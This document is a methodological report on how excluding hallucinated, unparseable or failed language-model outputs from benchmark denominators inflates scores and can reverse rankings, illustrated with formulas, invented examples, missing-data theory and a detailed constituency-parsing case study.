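# Dropping hallucinated and failed outputs before scoring language models: how it inflates results, how to detect it and how to report it

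## What does it mean to drop failures before scoring?

Dropping failures before scoring means removing some of a language model's outputs from an evaluation before computing the result. The result is usually an average over the test cases, such as the percentage of right answers. When a reply contains invented material, or no program can read it, or it never arrives, whoever runs the evaluation has to decide whether to keep that case in the denominator. Most such cases would score zero if they were kept, so removing them raises the average.

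Suppose a model answers ten questions about a document. Six answers are right, two are wrong, and two rest on passages that the document does not contain. If an evaluator drops the last two before scoring, the model gets six out of eight, or 75%. If the evaluator keeps them and counts them as wrong, the same answers score six out of ten, or 60%. The 75% is the model's accuracy on only the questions where it didn't invent a passage, so a reader who takes it as the accuracy on all ten will overestimate how often the model gives a right answer.

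### An evaluation in five steps

Software called an evaluation harness does nearly all of the work. It sends test cases to a model, reads the replies and computes the scores. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 57 harnesses and divided their workflow into stages, from installing the software to reporting the results. The five steps here cover only the part from sending a question to getting a score back, because that is where cases disappear.

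The harness first sends the case, usually over a network to a company's servers, and the request can fail before the model processes any of it. The provider may limit requests per minute. One model in *MANGO Arena* (2026), a test in which models place orders for companies in a simulated supply chain, lost calls to such a limit. An evaluator's own settings can also conflict with the provider's rules. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, describes a script that limited replies to five tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on a service that accepts no limit below sixteen. Every request returned an error message, which the script graded as an answer.

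Next the harness receives the reply, which may be empty or cut short. Many harnesses set a stop sequence, a string of characters that ends the model's output. In one benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, the stop sequence was a line break, so a model that wrote out its reasoning first was cut off before it gave an answer. Other models use up their whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and return no visible text, which also happened in *MANGO Arena*.

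The third step is to extract the answer. A program called a parser searches the reply for the part to grade, such as a letter, a number or a list of names. Parsers can be very literal. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), where models produce random draws from a stated distribution, the parser accepts "3" but rejects "The outcome is 3", although a person would read the same answer in both.

Then the harness checks the answer against the benchmark's answer key or the source text, or uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. A case can drop out here if the program discards the answer as unusable because it does not match the source, or if the judge's reply contains no readable verdict.

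Finally, the harness converts each verdict to a number, typically one for right and zero for wrong, and takes the average. A case without a verdict has an empty value, often written as NaN ("not a number"), and many averaging functions skip empty values. A case that failed at the first step can therefore remain in the data until this last step and only then be dropped from the score.

In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang (2026) measures two steps in this sequence separately, whether a reply could be graded at all and whether its answer was right. A single accuracy figure combines the two.

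### The terms

A hallucinated output contains material that the source text or the facts do not support. Only an expert would notice some hallucinations. A program can catch others, called source mismatches, in which the output should have reproduced or pointed to the input but does not. In *Constituency Parsing using LLMs*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked models to lay out the grammatical structure of sentences as trees. The models sometimes altered the words, such as by turning "84" into "81", which can be detected by comparing the words in the tree with those in the sentence. In *SEER*, a benchmark in which models pick out the phrases that express emotion in a text, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) ignore capitalization and punctuation and count a phrase as hallucinated if it does not appear in the text. This test is strict, since a phrase in which the model corrected a typing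 error would also fail.

An invalid output is one that the scorer cannot use because it is malformed, mismatched with the source or missing. Usage varies, so it helps to check what an author counts as "invalid". Bai and colleagues, for example, use the word only for trees with a broken structure, such as unmatched brackets, and call a tree "unfaithful" when its words differ from those in the sentence. A parse failure occurs when the scoring program cannot extract an answer from the reply.

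A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. The reply can still be well formed. In one condition of *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, the researchers removed the picture that a question refers to. Some models then returned a correctly formatted record with an empty answer and a note that the picture was missing.

Hallucinated outputs and invalid outputs overlap, but they are not the same. If a model answers a history question with a made-up name, the scorer can still mark the answer wrong and count it in the score. The answer is excluded only if a person or program treats the hallucination as a reason not to grade it.

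Coverage is the share of test cases that remain after exclusions, which is 80% in the ten-question example. The valid-only score uses only the cases with a usable output and is 75% in that example. The full-set score uses every test case and counts unusable outputs as wrong, which gives 60%, the valid-only score multiplied by coverage (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6). Berriche and colleagues call the two scores "correct-over-valid" and "correct-over-total", and they call the choice between them the denominator policy.

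### Removing an item and removing a case

Many answers have several parts, such as the phrases in a list, the products in a set of recommendations or the claims in a paragraph. This report calls each part an item and the test question a case, though some authors use "item" for the question. An evaluator who finds an invented item can delete only that item and grade the rest of the answer, or delete the whole case. Much confusion about "removing hallucinations" comes from treating these as the same.

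*SEER* scores a text by adding up how well the model's phrases match the reference phrases, then dividing by the number of phrases in the longer list. Suppose a text has four reference phrases, and a model returns all four correctly plus a fifth that it made up. If nothing is deleted, the text scores 4/5, or 0.8. If the evaluator deletes the invented phrase before scoring, the text scores 4/4, or 1. If the evaluator deletes the whole case, the text has no score and the average covers one text fewer.

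Sampath and colleagues use a harsher rule in a second version of the task, where the model must copy out the whole text and put markers around the phrases. They give zero to any reply with hallucinated text and keep it in the average, so one hallucination removes all credit for that text. Haystack, a toolkit for building question-answering systems, is more lenient. It splits an answer into statements and checks each one against the source passages, so an answer with one unsupported statement among five loses only part of its score and is still counted.

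Deleting an item from an answer can inflate the model's score for that case, as the rise from 0.8 to 1 shows, but the case still counts in the denominator of the overall score. It may even be the right thing to measure if the finished product would run the same filter before showing a user the list. Deleting a case changes which questions the score covers. If every item in an answer is invented, deleting the items leaves an empty answer, and the case is dropped only if the evaluator skips that answer instead of scoring it.

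### Why a case goes missing

Cases go missing for five main reasons, and the reason affects how a missing case should be scored. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* sets out how to treat each one. Inspect is an open-source evaluation harness from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

| Cause | Example | Treatment in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed | The reply has no answer in the requested format | Counts as wrong |
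| The model declined | A refusal | Normally earns zero and stays in the denominator |
| The judge failed | The judge's reply has no readable verdict | Leaves the average, with the label "unscored" |
| The infrastructure failed | A network error during scoring | Stops the run; if the evaluator lets the run continue, the case has no score |
| The test case was faulty | The reference answer is missing or unreadable | Same as an infrastructure failure |

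The manual describes a run of four cases: one right answer, one wrong answer, one error in the scoring code and one unreadable verdict from a judge. If the run continues after the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, or one right answer out of two, even though the harness sent four cases.

The table is based on whose output failed. MASEval's *exception handling*, documentation for a harness that tests AI agents, recommends much the same approach, counting the agent's errors against it and excluding the testing environment's errors from the score. Its sample printout shows 92 of 100 tasks scored and a success rate of 65.22% (60 out of 92).

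Attributing a failure to the model or to the evaluation setup is harder than these rules suggest. A model that hits the reply-length limit has failed to finish, but the evaluator chose the limit. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) counts both truncated and unreadable replies as wrong and tallies them separately for this reason. A model can also cause infrastructure failures. According to *Propensity Inference* (2026), a model's action might crash the test environment, or longer replies might lead to larger requests that fail more often. Retrying failed cases does not fully solve the problem. Inspect's *Handling Errors* warns that if a bug affects only certain inputs, those inputs get extra attempts and so more chances to succeed.

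Papers also disagree about how to score the same event. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) gives the model zero when a program that grades a single answer runs out of time. *JMed48k* marks a question wrong even if the software running the model broke down, so that every model's score has the same denominator. By contrast, under the rules in the table, an unreadable verdict from a judge does not lower the model's score.

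Faulty test cases differ from other failures because the fault does not depend on any model's reply. A harness detects reference answers that it cannot read, but not readable ones that are wrong. To find those, Berriche and colleagues flagged questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key, then checked them against outside sources, because disagreement alone does not prove that the key is wrong. A question that fails this check is faulty for every model, so an evaluator who removes it should remove it for all of them.

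### Disclosed and silent exclusion

An author discloses an exclusion by stating how many cases were excluded from the score and why. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which has models judge responsibility and blame, excludes replies without a readable label and lists the share of readable replies for each model, task and prompt style. *Sample What You Say* likewise reports the rate of rejected replies separately.

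Disclosing an exclusion does not show that it was justified. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) states that its accuracy figures leave out unreadable replies, but it also describes those replies as real failures of the models: contradictory answers, answers lost in thousands of tokens, and endless repetition of a character. Given that description, scoring these replies as zero seems more natural than excluding them.

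Silent exclusion means removing cases without reporting how many or why. It is often unintentional, and finding it in a paper is not evidence of an intent to deceive. For example, pandas, a widely used Python library for tables of data, skips empty values by default when it computes an average. Ragas, a toolkit that uses language models to grade other systems, can record NaN, which pandas treats as empty, when a model's output is not in the required format. A researcher who loads these results into a pandas table and takes the mean therefore drops the unreadable cases without writing any code to exclude them.

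Researchers also inherit such rules from existing scoring code. Evalb, the standard program for grading sentence trees, ignores invalid output, so Bai and colleagues gave such output a zero instead. One cybersecurity benchmark audited by Berriche and colleagues leaves unreadable answers out of the denominator on one of its tasks, and anyone who runs its scoring procedure unchanged does the same.

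Other tools report how many cases they skip. MLflow's evaluation function, as Microsoft documents it for users of the data platform Databricks, prints how many rows had judge errors, out of the total. Inspect stores the number of scored and unscored cases next to each result, but this count can miss failures when an evaluator runs every case several times. By default, Inspect averages the runs of each case before it counts cases. A case with one right answer and one unreadable verdict is therefore scored as fully right and isn't counted as unscored.

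Handling failures silently can also make a model look worse. In the first round of *MANGO Arena*, the simulation treated a failed call as an order for nothing and logged it as a rule violation, so a lost connection looked like a bad decision by the model. The researchers noticed this and began recording failed calls separately. Zhao and colleagues explain that such mistakes are easy to overlook because a harness produces an average rather than the pass or fail of an ordinary software test, so a fault may show up only as a slightly different number.

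## How large is the inflation, and when does it change a ranking?

The inflation depends on two quantities, the valid-only score and the share of cases dropped. Suppose a test has N cases, an evaluator drops m of them, and the model gets k of the rest right. The valid-only score, r, is k/(N − m), and the full-set score is k/N. Since k = r(N − m), the full-set score also equals r(1 − m/N), the valid-only score multiplied by coverage. The gap between the two scores is therefore:

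r − r(1 − m/N) = r × m/N

In the ten-question example, r is 75% and the evaluator drops 20% of the cases, so the gap is 0.75 × 0.2, or 15 percentage points. Because the gap is proportional to r, dropping the same share of cases adds more points to a high score than to a low one. Dropping 10% of the cases adds 9 points for a hypothetical model with a valid-only score of 90%, but 3 points for one with a score of 30%.

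The formula holds for any score that averages one result per case and counts a failed case as zero. This excludes pooled F1, which adds up matches over the whole test set before dividing, so long cases count more than short ones.

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) reports enough figures to check the formula on real data. Models were given a claim containing a number, along with the relevant evidence, and asked whether the claim was true. They included Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and a copy of it trained further on claims with altered numbers. On claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, the original Qwen3-8B gave no readable verdict in 281 of 750 cases (37.5%) and was right in 95.3% of the others. The formula predicts that its score on all 750 cases would be 35.7 points lower, which matches the reported 59.6%.

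### When two models change places

Imagine two models, A and B, that take a test of 1,000 cases. All of their figures are invented.

| Invented model | Cases dropped | Right answers | Valid-only score | Full-set score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 640 | 640/800 = 80% | 64% |
| B | 20 | 735 | 735/980 = 75% | 73.5% |

Model A leads Model B by 5 points if the evaluator drops the failures, but trails by 9.5 points if failures count as wrong. A user who sent all 1,000 cases to both models would get 95 more right answers from B.

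To state the condition generally, let A be the model with the higher valid-only score and write c for coverage. B leads on the full set when r_B × c_B is greater than r_A × c_A, which rearranges to:

c_B / c_A > r_A / r_B

The order reverses when the ratio of the coverages exceeds the ratio of the valid-only scores. Here it reverses because the coverage ratio is 0.98/0.80 = 1.225 and the score ratio is 0.80/0.75 ≈ 1.067. If A kept its valid-only score of 80%, it could fail on at most 81 cases and still lead on the full set. Two models with equal coverage can never change places, however many cases they both drop. When two models have almost equal valid-only scores, a one-point difference in coverage can reverse their order.

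Excluding unreadable replies can reverse a ranking. On AVeriTeC, the original Qwen3-8B beats the further-trained copy by 95.3% to 93.2% when unreadable replies are excluded. On the full set, the original falls to 59.6%, while the copy stays at 93.2% because it produced no unreadable replies.

A much closer contest comes from Li and Huang (2026), in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*. Their 2,492 multiple-choice questions concern Bazi, a traditional Chinese system for reading a person's fortune from the time of birth. Their main ranking counts invalid answers as wrong, and they also recalculated it without those answers. The top three models were:

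| Model | Invalid answers | Full-set score | Valid-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 4.98% | 75.56% (1st) | 79.52% (2nd) |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.24% | 75.08% (2nd) | 75.26% (3rd) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 5.98% | 74.84% (3rd) | 79.60% (1st) |

Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Max change places because their coverage ratio, 1.011, is larger than their score ratio, 1.001. GLM-5.3 trails Qwen3.8-Max by 4.3 points when invalid answers are dropped but leads by 0.2 on the full set. The margin between the ratios is narrower for this pair, at 1.061 for coverage and 1.058 for score. Neither order is firmly established, since Li and Huang found no statistically significant difference among the three models on the original, longer version of the test. They also reached all three through a mixture of online services, which may have caused some of the invalid answers.

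### Failures fall mostly on hard cases

The formula gives the gap between two scores, but it doesn't tell an evaluator what the model would have scored if every output had been usable. That depends on which cases are missing. In another invented test, half of the 1,000 cases are easy and half are hard. When its output is usable, the model is right on 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones. Its output is unusable on 5% of the easy cases and 45% of the hard ones. The expected counts are:

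| Invented test | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Usable outputs | 475 | 275 | 750 |
| Right answers | 427.5 | 137.5 | 565 |
| Right answers if every output were usable | 450 | 250 | 700 |

The valid-only score is 565/750, or about 75.3%. The full-set score is 56.5%, and the score with no failures would be 70%. The gap of 18.8 points between the valid-only and full-set scores has two parts. Lost answers account for 13.5 points, because the model would have got 135 of the dropped cases right if its output had been usable. The other 5.3 points come from selection by difficulty, because the exclusions raise the share of easy cases from 50% to 63%. This second part makes the valid-only score too high even for a reader who cares only about the quality of the answers and not about formatting.

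Real failures do tend to be more common on harder questions. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a pattern-matching parser could not find an answer in models' replies. For Llama-3 8B, the rate was 0.3% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and 25.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level ones. Most of the other models show the same pattern, but the smallest EuroLLM model, which rarely gave an answer the parser could find, had a slightly lower rate on GPQA. Yang, who capped replies at 2,048 tokens, found that 49 of 450 replies from Qwen models to MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, ended without a final answer. None of the 750 replies from Qwen and DeepSeek models to ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, did.

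Those comparisons are between different benchmarks, which differ in more than difficulty. Aarnes and Setty compare groups of claims within a single Spanish test set. Qwen3-8B gave no readable verdict on 42.5% of claims that were false before and after editing, 63.3% of claims that stayed true, and 75.6% of claims that an altered number had turned from true to false. Its accuracy on the readable replies fell across the same three groups, from 97.4% to 79.0% to 73.7%.

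The dropped claims were also harder for the further-trained copy, which answered every Spanish claim, including those on which the original failed. Its error rate, calculated from the published scores, was about 1.2% on the claims the original handled and 4.4% on those it did not.

Li and Huang's test makes it possible to roughly separate the two parts of the inflation. Questions that ask the model to interpret a birth chart make up 42% of the test but produced 258 of the 306 invalid answers. Qwen3.8-Max's valid-only score is 69.5% on these questions and 86.1% on questions about rules. Weighting these scores by each type's share of the full test gives 79.2%, only 0.4 points below the model's overall valid-only score. Nearly all of the 4.8 points of inflation therefore comes from lost answers. Selection within each type of question could add to the 0.4 points, but this calculation can't detect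 it.

Failed outputs don't always come from the harder problems. In *Pramana* (2026), which trains models to reason in the format of a school of Indian logic, a complex problem got a readable reply and a simpler one did not. That evaluation had only ten test problems, so it is weak evidence against the general pattern.

### The highest and lowest possible scores

An evaluator who knows nothing about the dropped cases can still bound the model's accuracy on the full test. The model would have k right answers out of N if every dropped case were wrong, and k + m if every one were right. The worst-case bounds are therefore k/N and (k + m)/N, which differ by m/N, the share of cases dropped. In the invented test of easy and hard cases, the bounds are 565/1,000 (56.5%) and 815/1,000 (81.5%).

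The valid-only score always lies between these bounds. Using it as the score for the whole test assumes that the model is right on the dropped cases as often as on the others. In the invented test, that would mean 75.3% of the 250 dropped cases, but the model was right on only 135 of them, or 54%.

The bounds become very wide when many replies are excluded. Qwen3-8B's accuracy of 73.7% on the Spanish claims that turned from true to false is based on readable replies to only 175 of the 717 claims, so the bounds run from 18% to about 94%.

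Aarnes and Setty write that the true value lies between the full-set and valid-only scores. That is likely when failures fall on hard cases, but it isn't guaranteed. In another of their experiments, which used a prompt with worked counterexamples, a strict parser rejected 58.3% of the replies. Nearly all of the rejected replies contained a verdict in the right format, followed by extra text. Accepting these raised accuracy on the readable replies from 85.7% to 90.2%, so the rejected replies had been right more often than the accepted ones. On edited claims that remained true, however, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.5%. Dropping unreadable replies can therefore hide right answers as well as wrong ones, and only the upper bound allows for that.

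### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians sort missing data into three categories by what the chance of being missing depends on, and a valid-only score should be read differently in each.

Data are missing completely at random if that chance has nothing to do with the case or its result, as when a server outage wipes out a random quarter of the replies. The valid-only score is then a fair estimate of the score with no failures, though less precise because it uses fewer cases. The full-set score is too low. If such an outage hit the invented model that would otherwise score 70%, its expected valid-only score would still be 70%, but its full-set score would be 52.5%. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, relies on this reasoning when it drops runs that end in a provider's error but gives zero to runs in which the model submits nothing or uses up its budget. It drops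 so few runs that any two models can still be compared on at least 156 tasks.

Data are called "missing at random" if the chance that a result is missing depends on something the evaluator has recorded, but not on the result itself once that information is taken into account. The invented test fits this description if the evaluator knows which cases are hard and if, among the hard cases, the dropped ones are no harder than the rest. The valid-only score of 75.3% is then biased, but the evaluator can correct it by averaging the scores for easy and hard cases in their original proportions. Half the cases were easy and half were hard, so this gives the true score of (90% + 50%)/2 = 70%.

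Data are missing not at random if the chance that a result is missing depends on the result itself, even among cases that look alike. Suppose the invented model's output on a hard case is unusable only when its answer would have been wrong. The 225 dropped hard cases would then contribute no right answers, and the score with no failures would be about 58.8%. The evaluator would see the same counts as before, and reweighting would still give 70%. The evaluator cannot tell from the data which of the two situations is real, and so must either defend an assumption or report bounds. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which has models imitate people answering surveys, excludes invalid replies but for this reason also reports the score with each of them counted as a failure.

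This last kind has a plausible mechanism. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) studies small models that grade the outputs of other models. Many of their unreadable verdicts were ties, hedges, or statements that the grader lacked the knowledge to decide. These replies had the wrong format because the grader had no clear answer to give. If models that answer questions behave similarly, their unreadable replies will contain fewer right answers than their readable ones, even among equally difficult questions.

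Which category a failure belongs to can be contentious. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) simulated all three kinds and classed safety refusals, along with rate limits and slow connections, as missing completely at random. The refusals in *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) look far from random. That paper tested whether LLM judges give the same verdict when an instruction is reworded, and one task used medical texts about COVID-19. Given the same prompts in that task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 24.7% of requests, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Rewording the instruction can also change whether a judge answers. When it does, keeping only the answered requests selects on one of the effects the experiment set out to measure.

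Qu and colleagues simulated data missing not at random by deleting every wrong answer to some of the questions. Their statistical method, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, still recovered the ranking of the models well. But the deletions affected all models on the same questions. A ranking is probably harder to recover when one model's wrong answers are deleted and another's are kept.

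### Scoring only the cases that every model handled

When models fail on different cases, their valid-only scores are computed on different sets of questions. A common remedy is to score every model on the common subset, the cases where all of them produced a usable output. The models are then compared on the same questions, but those questions are not a fair sample of the test. If all the models fail more often on hard cases, each model added to the comparison removes more hard cases than easy ones.

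Suppose three models take the invented test with the same failure rates as before (5% on easy cases and 45% on hard ones), and their failures are otherwise unrelated. All three produce usable output on about 429 easy cases and 83 hard ones, so the common subset is 84% easy. A model that would score 70% with no failures scores about 83.5% on the common subset, which is further from 70% than its own valid-only score of 75.3%. If the three models always failed on the same cases, the common subset would be the same as each model's own valid subset, and the score would stay at 75.3%.

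The common subset also hides the advantage of a model that handles hard cases reliably, because its correct answers to them are dropped whenever a weaker model fails. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, notes that a good answer is dropped if any other model left the question blank. The paper recalculates the scores on the 187 of 222 questions for which all 17 models returned text. No score changed by more than 1.3 points, and the top eight models kept their order. Fable, in first place, rose 1.2 points to 73.5%, while Gemini, in second, fell a point to 63.4%.

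Other checks of this type have also found small changes. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, was missing only 1.15% of its outputs, but these were concentrated in three models. GPT-5.6 Luna lacked 77 of its 270 outputs for workplace chat. Rescoring on complete scenarios moved seven models in the middle of the ranking but none at the top or bottom. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw little change when they limited the medical task to the 187 of 250 items that all three Claude judges had answered.

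Such stability suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on each model having its own set of questions. It can't show that the missing cases resemble the rest, because a case on which a model failed is absent from both that model's valid-only score and its score on the common subset. Bellibatlu and colleagues could place the rate of consistent verdicts only between 0.486 and 0.746 for the judge that declined a quarter of its requests.

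### Why confidence intervals do not reveal the bias

A confidence interval describes how much a score would vary if the evaluator drew new test cases and repeated the same procedure, including the exclusions. Each repetition would lose hard cases at the same rate, making every score too high by a similar amount, so the interval measures the variation among scores but not their shared inflation.

In the invented test, the usual 95% interval for 565 right answers out of 750 runs from about 72.2% to 78.4%. It contains neither the 70% the model would score with no failures nor the full-set score of 56.5%. With a hundred times as many cases, the interval would shrink to between 75.0% and 75.6%, still around the wrong value. The worst-case bounds would remain 25 points apart, because their width depends on the share of cases dropped, not the size of the test.

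The Spanish claims show the same problem with real data. Aarnes and Setty calculated the further-trained copy's lead over the original Qwen3-8B in three ways, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. The lead was 0.9 points (0.5 to 1.4) with unreadable replies excluded, 2.3 points (2.0 to 2.7) on the claims that both models handled, and 44.1 points (43.3 to 44.9) with unreadable replies counted as wrong.

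## What happened when language models were scored on parsing sentences?

Constituency parsing means dividing a sentence into nested phrases and labeling each one. In "Singapore is located in Asia", the words "in Asia" form a prepositional phrase (PP). That phrase belongs to the verb phrase (VP) "located in Asia", which belongs to the larger verb phrase "is located in Asia". With S for the sentence and NP for a noun phrase, the tree fits on one line:

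(S (NP Singapore) (VP is (VP located (PP in (NP Asia)))))

Parsing shows the effect of dropping failures unusually clearly because a program can detect invented or altered words, which are source mismatches, and because some older parsers never fail, which makes them a useful comparison. Most work on English tests parsers on section 23 of the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with trees drawn by hand. That section has about 2,400 sentences.

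### How a tree gets its score

A scorer treats each pair of brackets as a label plus the positions of the first and last words it covers. The tree above has six brackets. Suppose a model leaves out the inner verb phrase and gets the other five right. Its precision, the share of its brackets that are in the reference tree, is 5/5. Its recall, the share of the reference brackets that it found, is 5/6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If M is the number of matching brackets, G the number in the reference and T the number in the model's tree, it simplifies to:

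F1 = 2M / (G + T)

Here that is 10/11, or about 91%. For a whole test set, the standard scorer computes a pooled F1 from the totals of M, G and T.

That scorer is evalb, a program by Satoshi Sekine and Michael Collins. It compares word positions, so both trees must have the same words. In a 2006 guide on the wiki of ÚFAL, a computational linguistics institute in Prague, Dan Zeman warns that evalb otherwise reports a length or word mismatch and excludes the whole sentence. This can happen even when the parser copies every word correctly. Zeman describes a sentence with a single quotation mark that the reference tagged as punctuation and the parser tagged as a possessive ending. Evalb identifies punctuation by its tag and leaves it out, so it counted 19 words in the reference tree and 20 in the parser's. Zeman considers this a bug, since a tagging mistake should lower the tagging score, not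 remove the sentence.

Evalb does record what it drops, by giving each sentence a status code of 0 for "OK", 1 for "skip" or 2 for "error". The sample output on GitHub for *PYEVALB*, a Python version of the program, lists the number of valid sentences along with precision, recall and F1. If a researcher copies only the F1 into a paper, readers can't tell that sentences were dropped.

Researchers who score language models this way probably notice the mismatches. AllenNLP's *evalb_bracketing_scorer*, a tool for running evalb from Python, stops the evaluation after an adjustable number of errors, ten by default. A model that fails on 40% of sentences would reach that limit after about 25 sentences, and the researcher would have to raise it to get a score.

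### Parsers that could not finish a sentence

Scoring only the successful parses is older than language models. In *Apportioning Development Effort in a Probabilistic LR Parsing System through Evaluation* (1996), Carroll and Briscoe described a system that could parse about 80% of the sentences in a large collection of texts. It had 83% recall and 84% precision on a random sample of 250 sentences that it could parse. Because the paper also reported coverage, readers could see that these scores did not describe the whole collection.

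In early experiments for *Robust Probabilistic Predictive Syntactic Processing* (2001), Roark also scored only the sentences his parser completed, and he checked whether those sentences were easier. The parser read a sentence from left to right, discarded unpromising analyses and never went back, so it could fail to complete a sentence. He tried it with several versions of the same grammar on the 2,245 test sentences of up to 40 words. With the original version, it completed 34% of them and averaged 65.5% for precision and recall on those. With the best version, it completed 97% and averaged 73.2%.

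To measure sentence difficulty separately, Roark ran a second parser that searched every possible tree. Rewriting the grammar in this way does not change which tree is the most probable, so any difference in the second parser's score reflects the difficulty of the sentences. It averaged 76.4% on the 34% of sentences that the weak version could complete and 72.3% on the 97% that the stronger version could complete. The weak version was therefore scored on sentences that were about four points easier and still did worse, so its valid-only score understates how far behind it was.

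For his full model, Roark stopped dropping failures. When the parser could not complete a tree, he took the best partial one, attached the leftover words at the top and scored the result. The missing phrases lowered recall, and he still reported how often the parser failed.

Most later parsers avoid invalid trees because they keep the words of the sentence fixed and choose only the brackets around them. SEPar, the conventional parser that Bai and colleagues use for comparison, produced no invalid trees on any of their six test sets. A language model writes out the whole tree token by token, including the words, so it can leave brackets unbalanced or copy the sentence incorrectly.

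### What Bai and colleagues tested

Bai and colleagues first released their paper in 2023 and later added models from 2024, so the scores are not a guide to current models. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and open models from the OPT, LLaMA, Vicuna and Qwen families. Zero-shot prompts contained only instructions, while five-shot prompts also included five worked examples. The researchers also tested open models that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on 39,832 newspaper sentences. The test material was the Penn Treebank's newspaper text plus 1,000 sentences each of dialogue, forum posts, law, literature and reviews.

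They sorted hallucinated trees into three types:

- Over-generation: the tree has a different number of words from the sentence, often because the model repeated a passage or carried on writing.
- Word mismatch: the number of words is right, but the model changed at least one of them.
- Prediction failure: the model did not perform the task at all.

Averaged over the six test sets, 27.3% of the trees from zero-shot Qwen2.5-72B were of the first type, 5.6% of the second and 8.1% of the third. For the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, the figures were 5.2%, 1.8% and 0.2%.

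With their modified version of evalb, which gives invalid output a zero, Bai and colleagues calculated an overall F1 and published it next to the F1 on valid trees and the share of invalid trees:

| Model and text | Valid-only F1 | Overall F1 | Invalid trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, zero-shot, news | 72.56 | 57.99 | 41.58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, zero-shot, law | 73.42 | 53.59 | 50.40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, five-shot, news | 74.78 | 62.13 | 30.46% |
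| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned, news | 95.43 | 95.31 | 0.50% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned, law | 90.69 | 84.92 | 16.20% |
| SEPar, news | 95.72 | 95.72 | 0% |
| SEPar, law | 92.06 | 92.06 | 0% |

On legal text, SEPar leads the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B by 1.4 points when scoring excludes invalid trees and by 7.1 points when it includes them. The smaller gap suggests that a language model trained on news nearly matches a conventional parser on unfamiliar text. The larger gap suggests that it transfers much less well, mainly because it often fails to produce a usable tree.

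Scoring only valid trees reverses the order of law and news for zero-shot Qwen2.5-72B. Its valid-only F1 is slightly higher on law (73.42) than on news (72.56), but its overall F1 is 4.4 points lower on law because half of its trees for legal text were invalid. Valid-only scoring also understates the benefit of worked examples. On news, five examples raised the valid-only F1 by 2.2 points and the overall F1 by 4.1, because they helped the model produce more valid trees as well as better ones.

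A model that produces no valid trees has no valid-only F1, because the score would be zero divided by zero. This probably happened with OPT-6.7B and the original LLaMA-7B, which both had an overall F1 of 0.00 on news without examples in the prompt. If so, a table of valid-only scores would have to leave out the two worst models.

### Mixing two denominators

The choice can mislead readers even when nobody hides anything, as a comparison of two groups' results shows. Tian, Xia and Song (2024) had GPT-4 build trees in three stages and reported an F1 of 79.29, scored with standard evalb. In Bai and colleagues' own method, two additional models check a draft tree for broken structure and altered words, and the parser then revises it. With GPT-4 and five examples, this method reached an overall F1 of 78.57.

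Comparing each paper's headline figure puts the three-stage method ahead by 0.7 points, but only because its score covers valid trees alone while the checking method's covers the full set. To avoid this mismatch, Bai and colleagues reran the three-stage method and scored both methods on valid trees alone and on the full set. The rerun scored 79.96 on valid trees and 75.86 overall, with about 15% of trees invalid. The checking method scored 81.54 and 78.57, with about 8% invalid, so it leads by 1.6 points on valid trees and 2.7 overall.

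### Why the overall F1 does not fall further

Multiplying the valid-only score by coverage works for an average but not for this F1. Zero-shot Qwen2.5-72B produced valid trees for 58.4% of the news sentences and had a valid-only F1 of 72.56. Multiplying the two gives 42.4, far below the reported 57.99.

Much of the difference comes from pooling. For example, suppose a test has two sentences with ten reference brackets each. A model returns a tree with ten brackets for the first sentence, eight of them correct, and nothing for the second. On the first sentence alone, precision, recall and F1 are all 80%. When the brackets from both sentences are pooled, recall falls to 8/20, but precision stays at 8/10 because the missing tree adds no wrong brackets. The pooled F1 is 2 × 8 / (20 + 10), or 53.3%, while averaging the two sentences' F1 scores would give 40%.

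A pooled F1 can be higher when a model returns nothing for a sentence than when it returns a poor tree. If the same model had returned ten brackets for the second sentence with only one right, its F1 would have been 2 × 9 / (20 + 20), or 45%, which is lower than for returning nothing. In general, an extra tree raises the pooled F1 only if its precision is more than half of the F1 without it. Keeping failed sentences in the denominator therefore penalizes failures less in a pooled score than in an average over sentences.

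Pooling still does not fully account for the 57.99. Suppose that the valid trees have about as many brackets as their references, and that the failed sentences are of average size and contribute no brackets from the model. The overall F1 should then be:

2 × 0.7256 × 0.584 / (1 + 0.584) ≈ 53.5%

Changing the balance between precision and recall does not close the gap. Even with perfect recall on the valid trees, which is implausible, the result would be only 57.7%. With equal precision and recall, the result would reach 57.99% only if the valid 58% of sentences contained about 67% of all the reference brackets, which would mean that the model failed mostly on short sentences. The reverse is more likely, since Bai and colleagues found that the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B produced unmatched brackets especially often in long sentences.

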